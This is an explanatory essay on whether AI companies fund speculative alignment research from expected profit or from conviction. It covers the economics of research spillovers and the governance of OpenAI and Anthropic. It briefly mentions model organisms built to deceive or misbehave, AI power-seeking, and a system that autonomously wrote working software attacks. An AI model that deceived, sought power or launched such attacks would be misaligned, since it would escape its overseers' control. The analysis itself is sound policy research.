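# Founder Conviction or Expected Payoff: Why AI Companies Fund Speculative Alignment Research

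## What speculative alignment research is and the two explanations for its funding

Speculative alignment research aims to make future, more capable AI systems act as their developers intend. Its usefulness depends on systems and problems that may never arise. Some frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, fund it even though it brings in no revenue and they have no product in view. One common explanation, the payoff explanation, is that companies expect the research to raise profit or the value of the company. The other, the conviction explanation, is that leaders or staff think the research is right or necessary, whether or not it pays. The reason affects how long the funding will last, because a budget based on expected profit is more likely to survive a change of chief executive than one based on a single person's conviction.

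### Alignment for today's products and for future systems

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "alignment" to mean making AI systems act as their developer intends. This takes work because a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and predicting text well does not by itself make it a good assistant. If a user types a question, the model may well add three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

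InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, shows how alignment can improve a product. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) explains that the company had people write good answers to prompts that customers had submitted and rank several of the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI then trained a "reward model" on the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer, and adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), required less than 2% of the computation and data used to train GPT-3. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al.) reports that human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the 175-billion-parameter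 GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its paid service.

RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. When raters cannot check a model's proof or program, they end up rewarding whatever looks right. Researchers call work on this problem "scalable oversight", and one line of it is weak-to-strong generalization. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a system that outperforms them at everything, so researchers substitute a weak model for the human supervisor and a stronger model for the future system. They train the strong model on the weak model's labels and measure whether it only copies the weak model's mistakes or outperforms it.

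*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a variant of weak-to-strong training in which the weak model only criticises the strong model's answers, without having to solve or judge the whole task. The strong model improved on both reasoning and alignment tests. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports, based on theory and tests on hundreds of saved model versions, that weak-to-strong generalization appears only after enough pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Without it, noise in the weak labels overwhelms the strong model's learning. The research is speculative because nobody yet knows whether any of these results carry over from a weak model to a human supervisor, and from today's strong models to much stronger ones.

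The two kinds of work overlap, and Delaney and colleagues say that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. One reason is that techniques move from one kind of work to the other. OpenAI described InstructGPT as the first use in its product of alignment research it had pursued for several years, so an observer early in those years could fairly have called that work speculative. Another reason is that a shortage of competent supervisors is a problem for safety and also limits how much a model can learn. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats that shortage as an obstacle to more capable models, and a method that removed it would help with both safety and capabilities.

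Speculative research can also become practical as AI systems improve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's grading of AI companies, describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. In computer security, supervising a model that outperforms most of its supervisors is already a practical problem. Whether a project counts as speculative therefore depends on the date. It is also a matter of degree, based on how far off the project's use is and how uncertain that use is.

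### The payoff explanation

Delaney and colleagues name three business reasons for safety research. It can give a company a good reputation, which attracts customers and skilled staff and reduces the damage from an accident. It may also help the company comply with regulation, and some of it makes the product more useful, as RLHF did.

The case for speculative work builds on the last of these. Many profit-seeking companies invest years ahead, so following incentives does not have to mean being short-sighted. RLHF went from the research literature to the default product, and a company that had dropped every alignment project without an early customer would have dropped that one too. Speculative research can also serve as insurance. A frontier company's main cost is compute, meaning the chips and chip time it uses to train, study and run models. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing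 by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the resulting models behave in ways that customers or regulators will not accept, the company loses much of that money, which is far more than a research team costs.

However, this reasoning favours some kinds of alignment research much more than others. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques close to RLHF, where returns are faster and more likely, and to neglect techniques such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They also thought that some work on power-seeking, the tendency of a system to gather resources and influence as a means to its goals, could lower a product's value by limiting what it can do. A company may also pay for a discovery that everyone uses. Its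 captured share, the part of a project's total benefit that the funder receives as profit, is small when rivals can read the paper and the public gets most of the safety benefit. The next section calculates how small that share can be before a profit-seeking company should refuse to fund the project.

### The conviction explanation

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) supports the conviction explanation with a quotation from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. In it, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. Someone who holds this view sees the research as part of the company's purpose and revenue as the means of paying for it, so asking whether the research pays for itself confuses the means with the end.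 The conviction explanation also covers the cases that the payoff explanation handles worst, where the benefit is remote and goes mostly to other people.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that the values of leaders and employees might produce more safety research than business incentives would, and noted that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect which topics companies research, and because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow. They made an exception for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal numbers. Anthropic had produced 12 of the papers they found on this topic, and they suggested that the company's particular values and history might be the cause. They also suggested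 that such papers help with hiring.

"Conviction" covers two different things, and a little notation separates them. Let B be the total benefit if the research is needed and works, p the probability of that, s the captured share and C the cost. A company that cares only about profit funds the research when

p × s × B > C.

Conviction as belief is an unusually high estimate of how likely or how soon dangerous AI is. It raises p. Leaders with this conviction give nothing up by their own lights; they make an investment that people with ordinary estimates would turn down. Conviction as value is a willingness to give up profit for a benefit to others. It adds some weight w, between 0 and 1, to the part of the benefit that the company does not capture, and the condition becomes

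p × [s + w(1 − s)] × B > C.

With w at zero, this is the profit-seeker's rule again. So conviction as belief is a version of the payoff explanation with an unusual number in it, which may account for much of the disagreement between the two camps. If evidence mounted that the danger was remote, funding that rests on belief would shrink even if the funders cared no more about profit than before. Funding that rests on value would be less affected, but it would still be affected because p multiplies everything.

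It also matters whether the conviction belongs to leaders or staff. Leaders set budgets. Staff control only their own labour, but this gives them strong leverage at a company that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers. If enough of them would leave without a serious alignment programme, even leaders who care nothing for the subject have a business reason to fund one, so the staff's conviction creates an expected payoff for the company.

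Founders can also write a conviction into a company's legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A mission guardian is a person or body with legal power to protect such a purpose against investors. Anthropic's guardian is a trust that elects some of the company's directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

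### Telling the explanations apart

When the same spending serves both a company's mission and its profits, it isn't evidence of which one motivated it. Anthropic's bet makes this common, because a company has to sell products to stay at the frontier. Evidence of motive can come only from events in which mission and profit require different choices. The table lists five such events and the circumstances in which even they would not distinguish the two explanations.

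| Event | Payoff explanation | Conviction explanation | Predictions coincide if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme's sponsor leaves | Funding holds, because the business case remains | Funding falls | Successors or staff share the sponsor's conviction |
| Revenue falls | The company cuts the programme early, along with other distant projects | The company cuts other distant projects first | The company is close to running out of money |
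| A rival gains | Staff and compute move to products | The programme keeps its share | Leaders think the mission depends on staying at the frontier |
| The results have no buyer | The company stops | The company carries on | Hiring, reputation or regulation repays the cost |
| The research would delay a product | The company ships on time | The company waits | An accident would cost more than the delay |

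A determined defender of the payoff explanation can nearly always find a benefit to the company's reputation, so the row about results with no buyer, which looks the most decisive, is hard to apply in practice. A delay is better evidence when outsiders can estimate how much money it cost the company.

The leadership-change test compares a programme's funding before and after its sponsors leave to see whether the funding depended on them. A sharp fall under a successor who cares less is evidence for conviction among leaders. Steady funding is evidence for a business case, or for staff the company needs to keep. But sponsors often resign because the funding has already started to fall, so their departure can be a result of the cuts rather than the cause. Revenue and competition may also have changed in the same months. The best-known case for the test is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which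 worked on supervising systems more capable than people.

All of this requires tracking how much money, compute and staff a company gives to speculative work over time, and what it publishes. Companies disclose little of this information. Total spending is often known, as with You's figure for Anthropic, but the share spent on alignment can't be worked out from the total alone.

The one partial disclosure about compute comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is one company's estimate for about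 a week, and "safety work" can include both filters for current chatbots and studies of systems that do not exist. The percentage also can't be applied to the $10 billion, because it covers only research and development compute.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, went further and proposed that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours and publish the totals. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they separate capabilities research from everything else, and speculative alignment research would need its own category. They estimate the error at about 6% under strict auditing. If that error applied to the same total, it would be as large as Anthropic's entire reported safety share.

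Headcount data is no more informative. The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies to report how many full-time technical staff worked on safety and to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Five returned the survey. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+", and those people work on product safety. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it.

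That leaves published work, which anyone can count. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better use of human feedback, and only one paper concerned "model organisms", AI systems deliberately built to deceive or otherwise misbehave. The human-feedback group includes both RLHF and debate, mixing the most saleable alignment research with some of the most speculative, so these figures support the payoff explanation less than they appear to. Companies also leave some research unpublished to keep an advantage over competitors, to avoid helping attackers, or because nobody wanted to write it up. And counting papers gives a short theoretical note the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips for a month.

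## When a profit-seeking company would pay for it

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) argued that private companies would pay for less basic science than society could use, because a company captures only part of the gain from new knowledge. This became the standard view among economists, and alignment research has the same problem.

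### Why companies underfund research that others can use

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his earlier paper. According to the abstract, the earlier paper's central claim is that basic research makes later inventions possible, and that their range is often wide and unpredictable. A company with a few products can profit only from the inventions that suit its business.

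Arrow treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why a market economy produces too little of it. One is risk, because nobody can predict the result of research from its cost, and a company can't insure itself against failure without weakening its incentive to succeed. A large corporation can run many small projects and cover the losses from failures with the profits from successes, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

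The company also has trouble collecting payment. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. Everyone who picks the metal for that reason uses the result, and so does an inventor who then tests related metals, but no workable patent system could charge them all. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Selling the information directly is hard too, because a buyer can't judge it before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterwards.

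Arrow's remaining reason is that information costs the same to produce however many people use it. It spreads furthest when it is free, but then the producer earns nothing from it. He concluded that companies would underinvest most in basic research, whose results are used only in further research.

All of this applies to alignment. The investment is risky in two ways, since the research may fail and the problem may never arise. The result is often a training method, which a rival can copy from a paper or learn by hiring one of the inventors. If the company charges for the method or keeps it secret, fewer models become safer, so a larger captured share, s, tends to come with a smaller total benefit, B.

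The share of the benefit that a company captures also shrinks as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this point to frontier companies. If a company worth $100 billion causes a trillion dollars of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the loss, so that is the most it could have saved by funding research that prevented the accident.

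Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects competition to deal with frequent failures such as hallucination, in which a model presents made-up claims as fact. Customers notice these failures, and a company that fixed them would win business. He sees no such clear advantage for a company that works on preventing rare catastrophes. Like Delaney and colleagues, he suspects that companies neglect more exploratory research because they would have to pay up front for benefits that spread to everyone.

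Trout's evidence for neglect is weaker than his theory. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday harms like biased decisions, the same share wanted more priority but fewer chose "much more", and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But these answers are opinions about priorities and don't measure what any company spends.

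Nelson's second thoughts weaken the pessimistic case a little. In 1959 he had partly accepted the common view that basic researchers don't think about practical uses, but studying the transistor changed his mind. Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and trying to explain why led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson places computer science in "Pasteur's Quadrant", Donald Stokes's name for fields that seek deep understanding in order to solve practical problems. Some problems in alignment research are already practical too, so a company has a better chance of using the results than Arrow's account of basic research suggests.

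### Why some companies pay for basic research anyway

American businesses performed nearly 26% of the country's basic research in 2015, at a cost of over $22 billion, according to *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017). Why companies fund such research is an old puzzle. *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (Rosenberg, 2009; first published as an article in 1990) starts from the common view that society gains more from basic research than the companies that pay for it do.

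One of Rosenberg's answers is that companies need researchers to use other people's research. Published knowledge is free to read, but someone has to find it, judge it and adapt it. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) names this ability and argues that it depends largely on what a company already knows. A frontier company with no alignment researchers could hardly tell which published methods would work on its own models. Even a company that planned to borrow everything from universities and rivals would therefore want a few such researchers, though this is a poor reason for a large budget.

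A head start is also worth money, because the company that discovers a method can build it into its next model before rivals do. Trout thinks leaders of frontier companies spend more on research because they see enormous stakes in being first to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. But that belief raises spending on whatever helps them get there first. A head start in alignment is profitable if it makes the next model more useful or lets the company release it sooner, which much speculative work does not do.

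Rosenberg also regarded basic research as a very long-term investment, according to AcaWiki's summary of his article. It suits established companies that can plan far ahead, and small ones whose backers accept long odds in the hope of a large payoff. Frontier companies include both types. The venture-backed ones have investors who accept that risk, but Trout argues that pressure to grow revenue quickly makes these companies fear falling behind a rival more than a rare accident. Rosenberg described some industrial discoveries that applied researchers made by accident while working on something else. Others helped a company show its competence to an unusual buyer, such as a government that is the only customer. A frontier company bidding for government work might value its alignment papers for that reason, and they may also help it hire.

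Market structure also affects how much of the benefit from research a company can keep. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, studied American firms of the 1920s and 1930s. Those that invested in science tended to be near the technical frontier and to depend on subjects in which American universities were weak. This was especially true of large firms with few competitors, because they could keep more of the benefit. Frontier AI looks similar, since a handful of companies own the largest models and few universities can afford the compute to train one. This raises the share of the benefit a company can capture from research that needs such models, but not from theoretical work that can be done without them.

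*Back to Basics* tested these reasons against each other. Arora and colleagues followed 4,736 publicly listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 and counted the scientific papers their employees published. They took citations of those papers in the company's own patents as a sign that it was using its research, and citations in rivals' patents as a sign that the benefit had leaked out. Companies published more when they used the research themselves and less when close rivals used it. One citation by the company itself raised future publications about as much as four citations by others lowered them.

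Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, describe the private return to research as a balance between the benefit of using one's own science and the cost of rivals using it. They conclude that neither reputation and hiring nor absorbing outside science can be the main motive. If companies did research mainly to impress customers or attract scientists, citations by rivals should have encouraged them, because citations bring recognition. The data are old, and patents are an uncertain guide to AI companies, which can put a method into a model without patenting it. Still, this account fits RLHF, which OpenAI used in its own product, and it implies that a profit-seeking company has little reason to fund work that its own engineers have no use for.

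### Tsoy's model of a provider and its clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much a profit-seeking AI company would spend on safety if its customers bore the cost of accidents. One company, the provider, sells access to a language model to several client firms that compete with each other. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, and the provider loses nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

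1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The clients choose how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy it all.

A client's cost per unit of output is

a + b / N^β,

where N is the total amount of safety training behind its version of the model. The cost a would remain even after perfect training, b sets how expensive the avoidable errors are, and β sets how quickly extra training removes them. The first examples help a great deal and later ones less, in line with the scaling laws that researchers have found for language models.

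The client's own k examples count in full. The provider's n examples count only as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, because general data fits each client's task less well. If ρ is one half, 10,000 examples from the provider help a client as much as 100 of its own. But the provider only has to train once for every client to benefit.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, because each participant anticipates the later stages. In the last stage, a client with lower costs sells more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. One stage earlier, the client adds safety training until another example would cost more than it saves. If the provider has already done some of this training, the client does that much less. So as long as clients are still adding training, extra work by the provider saves them money but doesn't change the final level of safety.

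The bargaining stage determines who gets the savings. Under a flat subscription, the provider receives a fraction φ of the gain from each deal, where φ is its bargaining power. A per-token fee (a token is a small chunk of text that providers use to measure usage) brings in less, because it makes the client less competitive and costs the client more than the provider gains.

The provider knows all this when it chooses its own safety training. It pays the whole cost and collects only part of the benefit. Take the case with subscriptions in which clients still do some training themselves. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider's investment, as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the profit of the provider and clients together, is

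φ^(1/(1 − ρ)).

When φ and ρ are both one half, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the group. The clients would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each one negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much training to do.

Clients, by contrast, usually spend more on safety than the group's profit would justify, because part of what a client gains from a safer chatbot is business taken from a competitor, which adds nothing to the group's profit. When the provider does all the training, its fees reflect this competitive demand, which can raise its investment too, so Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest.

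An appendix extends the model to several providers. If clients find it costly to switch, competition between providers lowers the fees and leaves safety investment unchanged. This result does not address the worry about a race between AI companies, because Tsoy's providers compete for clients and lose nothing by taking their time. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is concerned with companies that cut corners because being first matters.

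Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, so it applies to speculative alignment research only by analogy. In the model, clients already suffer from the errors, know roughly what they cost, and can rely on more data to reduce them. Speculative research deals with failures that no client has suffered and that more data may not fix. In both cases, the provider pays for safety first and bargains for a share of the benefit later. Its position is probably worse for catastrophic risk, because most victims would have no contract with the provider and so no way to pay it for prevention, whereas a client such as a travel agency can offer a higher fee for a safer chatbot.

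### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the beliefs of the person who sets the budget. A research programme costs $300 million now. If the problem turns out to be real and the research succeeds, the result will be worth $10 billion in five years, and the company will capture 25% of that. The company discounts future money at 15% a year, which means that it treats $1.15 next year as equal to $1 now. Success is therefore worth

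0.25 × $10 billion / 1.15⁵ ≈ $1.24 billion

to the company today. The break-even probability is $300 million divided by $1.24 billion, or about 24%. A profit-seeking leader who thinks success is more likely than that funds the programme, and one who thinks it less likely refuses.

The probability p is the chance that the company will need the research multiplied by the chance that the research will work if needed. Suppose two leaders have read the same papers, care only about profit, and agree that the research has an even chance of working if needed. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will need it, so p is 40% and the programme has an expected gain of about $197 million. The other thinks the chance is 20%, so p is 10% and the programme has an expected loss of about $176 million. The first leader would fund the programme and the second would not.

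Timing also affects the break-even probability, which would be about 18% if the benefit arrived in three years and about 49% if it took ten. A leader who expects dangerous systems soon can therefore consider a programme profitable when someone who expects them a decade from now considers it unprofitable, even if both are sure that the systems will come.

A leader who puts p at 10% may still fund the programme out of concern for others. In today's money the full benefit is worth $4.97 billion, and a 10% chance of it is worth $497 million, which is more than the programme costs. The company's own quarter isn't enough, so the leader has to give some weight w to the other three-quarters:

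$497 million × (0.25 + 0.75w) = $300 million.

The solution is w ≈ 0.47, so a leader who values a dollar of benefit to strangers at about 47 cents or more would pay for the programme. This assumes that the leader discounts benefits to others at the company's 15% rate. A leader who thinks a company's cost of capital is no reason to care less about people five years from now, and so uses 3% for those benefits, would only need to value that dollar at about 27 cents.

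| Chance that the research is needed and works | Value placed on a dollar to others | Expected gain, by the leader's own reckoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | nothing | +$197 million | Fund |
| 10% | nothing | −$176 million | Refuse |
| 10% | 50 cents | +$11 million | Fund |
| 5% | a full dollar | −$51 million | Refuse |

The last row shows that altruism doesn't guarantee funding. With these numbers, a leader who cares equally about strangers and the company's profit still refuses to fund the research when p is below about 6%, because the money would do more good elsewhere.

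The table also shows a limit of the leadership-change test. If the leader in the second row takes over and cancels the programme, the predecessor may have been the one in the first row, who expected to make money, or the one in the third, who expected to lose it and paid for the sake of others. Outsiders would see the same cut in both cases, so the test can show that the funding depended on the leader who left, but not that this leader was an altruist.

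The cut also isn't evidence that either leader was unreasonable. Nelson came to think that he and Arrow had been wrong to treat the uncertainty of research as a well-defined set of probabilities. He wrote in 2006 that the people involved often hadn't imagined the path that events took, so they could hardly have assigned it a probability. An estimate of 10% or 40% for a problem with systems that don't exist yet is a judgement made under this kind of uncertainty, and no record of past cases can settle it. Trout adds that young industries full of venture-backed companies attract overconfident people. Overconfidence could raise or lower p, since an optimist may think both that the research will succeed and that nobody will need it.

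### Observations that separate belief from value

We can distinguish what a company believes from what it values when a decision depends on only one of them. The clearest example is the decision whether to publish after the research has succeeded. Suppose that if the company keeps the method secret, only its own models become safer, and the total benefit is $3 billion, of which it captures 60%, or $1.8 billion. If it publishes, every developer can use the method and the total benefit rises to $10 billion, but the company's share falls to 10%, or $1 billion.

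A profit-seeker keeps the method secret. How likely the danger is makes no difference, because p multiplies both options equally and cancels out. A leader who gives weight w to other people's benefit publishes when

1 + 9w > 1.8 + 1.2w,

which is true for any w above about 0.10. So a company that gives away a method it could have profited from keeping has shown some concern for others, whatever its leaders believe about the future.

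A company's decision to fund work that rivals can use freely is also evidence about its motives, even before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. In the example, the $300 million cost is about 6% of the full benefit in today's money. If the company's leader sees a 40% chance that the programme will be needed and will work, the company has to capture about 15% of the benefit to break even. Greater confidence lowers that share, but even a leader who is certain needs about 6%. If open publication cuts the company's share below that, the programme loses money, and the reason for funding it has to be value or some benefit that the calculation leaves out.

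Publishing safety research can benefit the company, which makes its motives harder to judge in real cases. Publication brings recruits and a good name, and it can protect the company from its rivals' mistakes. Trout points to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, after which the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. A frontier company that fears a similar AI accident has a selfish reason to share its safety methods with competitors. It has much less reason to share a method that would also improve their products, so sharing one is stronger evidence of concern for others.

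Joint funds are less generous than they look. Felstead describes the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose six companies could each capture 10% of the benefit in the example. One company paying the full $300 million would need a probability of about 60% to break even, but if the six split the cost equally, each would pay $50 million and need only about 10%. Sharing the cost solves much of the problem that Nelson and Arrow described, and six purely self-interested companies might agree to it. According to Felstead, companies worry that antitrust authorities will object when competitors work together, so the lack of a larger fund doesn't prove that companies are indifferent.

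A company's response when rivals start to use its research can also show why it funds that research. The companies that Arora and colleagues studied cut back. A leader who funds alignment for the sake of others has less reason to cut back, and one who gives strangers' benefits full weight has no reason to, because a benefit counts the same whether it goes to the company or to someone else. If competitors begin to use a company's alignment papers and the company doesn't cut its alignment budget, that is evidence that its leader values the benefit to others, as long as the company's own use of the research hasn't also grown.

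If a company funds alignment research because its leader believes AI is dangerous, the funding should shrink when the leader comes to think the danger is unlikely. Outsiders can check this only if the leader put an estimate on record before the decision, since anyone can produce a suitable probability afterwards. A leader who believes in the danger but cares only about profit would also favour projects that protect the company's own models over equally promising ones that would mainly protect people from other developers' models.

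## Company charters and voting rights

A company's founding documents record what its leaders were willing to promise before they knew what keeping those promises would require. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written unusual ones. Such a document could protect speculative alignment research only if it reserved money, compute or a team for that research, and if someone other than management had the power to enforce this.

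### OpenAI's Charter and its 2025 conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which gives its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. This is a duty to fund AI research in general, but it does not specify alignment research or an amount.

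OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. In the section on long-term safety, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and to encourage other developers to adopt the results. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project with similar values and a serious concern for safety that came close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

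Few profit-seeking companies would promise to stop competing when they were close to succeeding, so the clause is good evidence of conviction in 2018. But OpenAI had no product to give up at the time, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. The charter also promises safety research but sets no budget for it. Few people could have enforced the charter, because a nonprofit has no shareholders, and typically only its directors and the state attorney general can sue.

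When OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, it set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit's control and sold shares in them. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, and one subsidiary's partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit. In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to replace this structure. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), the changes would have moved control from the nonprofit to the business and, reportedly, removed the caps. In a public letter, a group that included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan.

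The result, in October 2025, was a compromise. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the stock. The profit caps were removed, but a memorandum with California's attorney general confirmed that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that, on questions of safety and security, the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

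That last condition comes closer than anything else in either company's documents to requiring a sacrifice, but it still lets the directors decide how much long-term research the mission needs. The committee's power to halt a release could force OpenAI to spend money on safety, but mostly on fixing the model it wants to release. OpenAI could skip research on how to supervise systems that don't exist yet without delaying a launch.

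Day-to-day authority also remains with management. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar he interviewed, thinks it is hard for people in that position not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, joined that board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the business's board.

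Critics have also focused on the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. The company's tax return for 2023 gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The return for 2024 left out both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The new mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, uses the wording of OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so the removal of "safely" is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind about safety. The removal of the financial phrase fits better with the company's preparations at the time to give investors ordinary shares.

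### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and announced on 20 November that it had completed the share sale at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, describes the same division of power as the October filing. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
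|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
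| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is responsible for protecting Anthropic's mission. When Anthropic first described it, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's power to choose directors was due to grow in stages to cover a majority of the board. The trust can now choose four of the seven directors. The general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders' share of that vote is enough to win all three.

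The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The founders can also fill three seats alone, so the last seat needs the agreement of both groups. If they disagreed about safety, neither could choose a majority of the board alone.

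The trust also cannot set a research budget. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors, but Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, doubts that they could remove a majority even if they wanted to.

None of the provisions these lawyers and reporters describe sets aside money, compute or staff for long-term research. The only fixed quantity is a gift of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its Public Benefit Fund about 5% of the company, in 846.8 million Class N shares. At the offer price those shares were worth about $70 billion, far more than any company is known to spend on alignment. But "public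 benefit" can cover almost any good cause, and a fund that gives money away does not guarantee a research team inside the company.

Enforcement is just as loose. The directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance those interests, so someone harmed by an AI system has no right to bring such a suit as a victim. In a company as large as Anthropic, shareholders need $2 million of stock to sue. Judges then apply the business judgment rule, under which they don't second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

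The trustees answer to much the same people. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company can sue the trustees, and that groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this is odd, because shareholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

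### How long the founders and the trust keep their powers

The founders' share lasts until fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Two of three remaining founders could therefore still direct 50.1% of the general vote, even after giving away nearly all their stock, because their voting power doesn't depend on how much they own.

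After the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect. The trust's share has no expiry date. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

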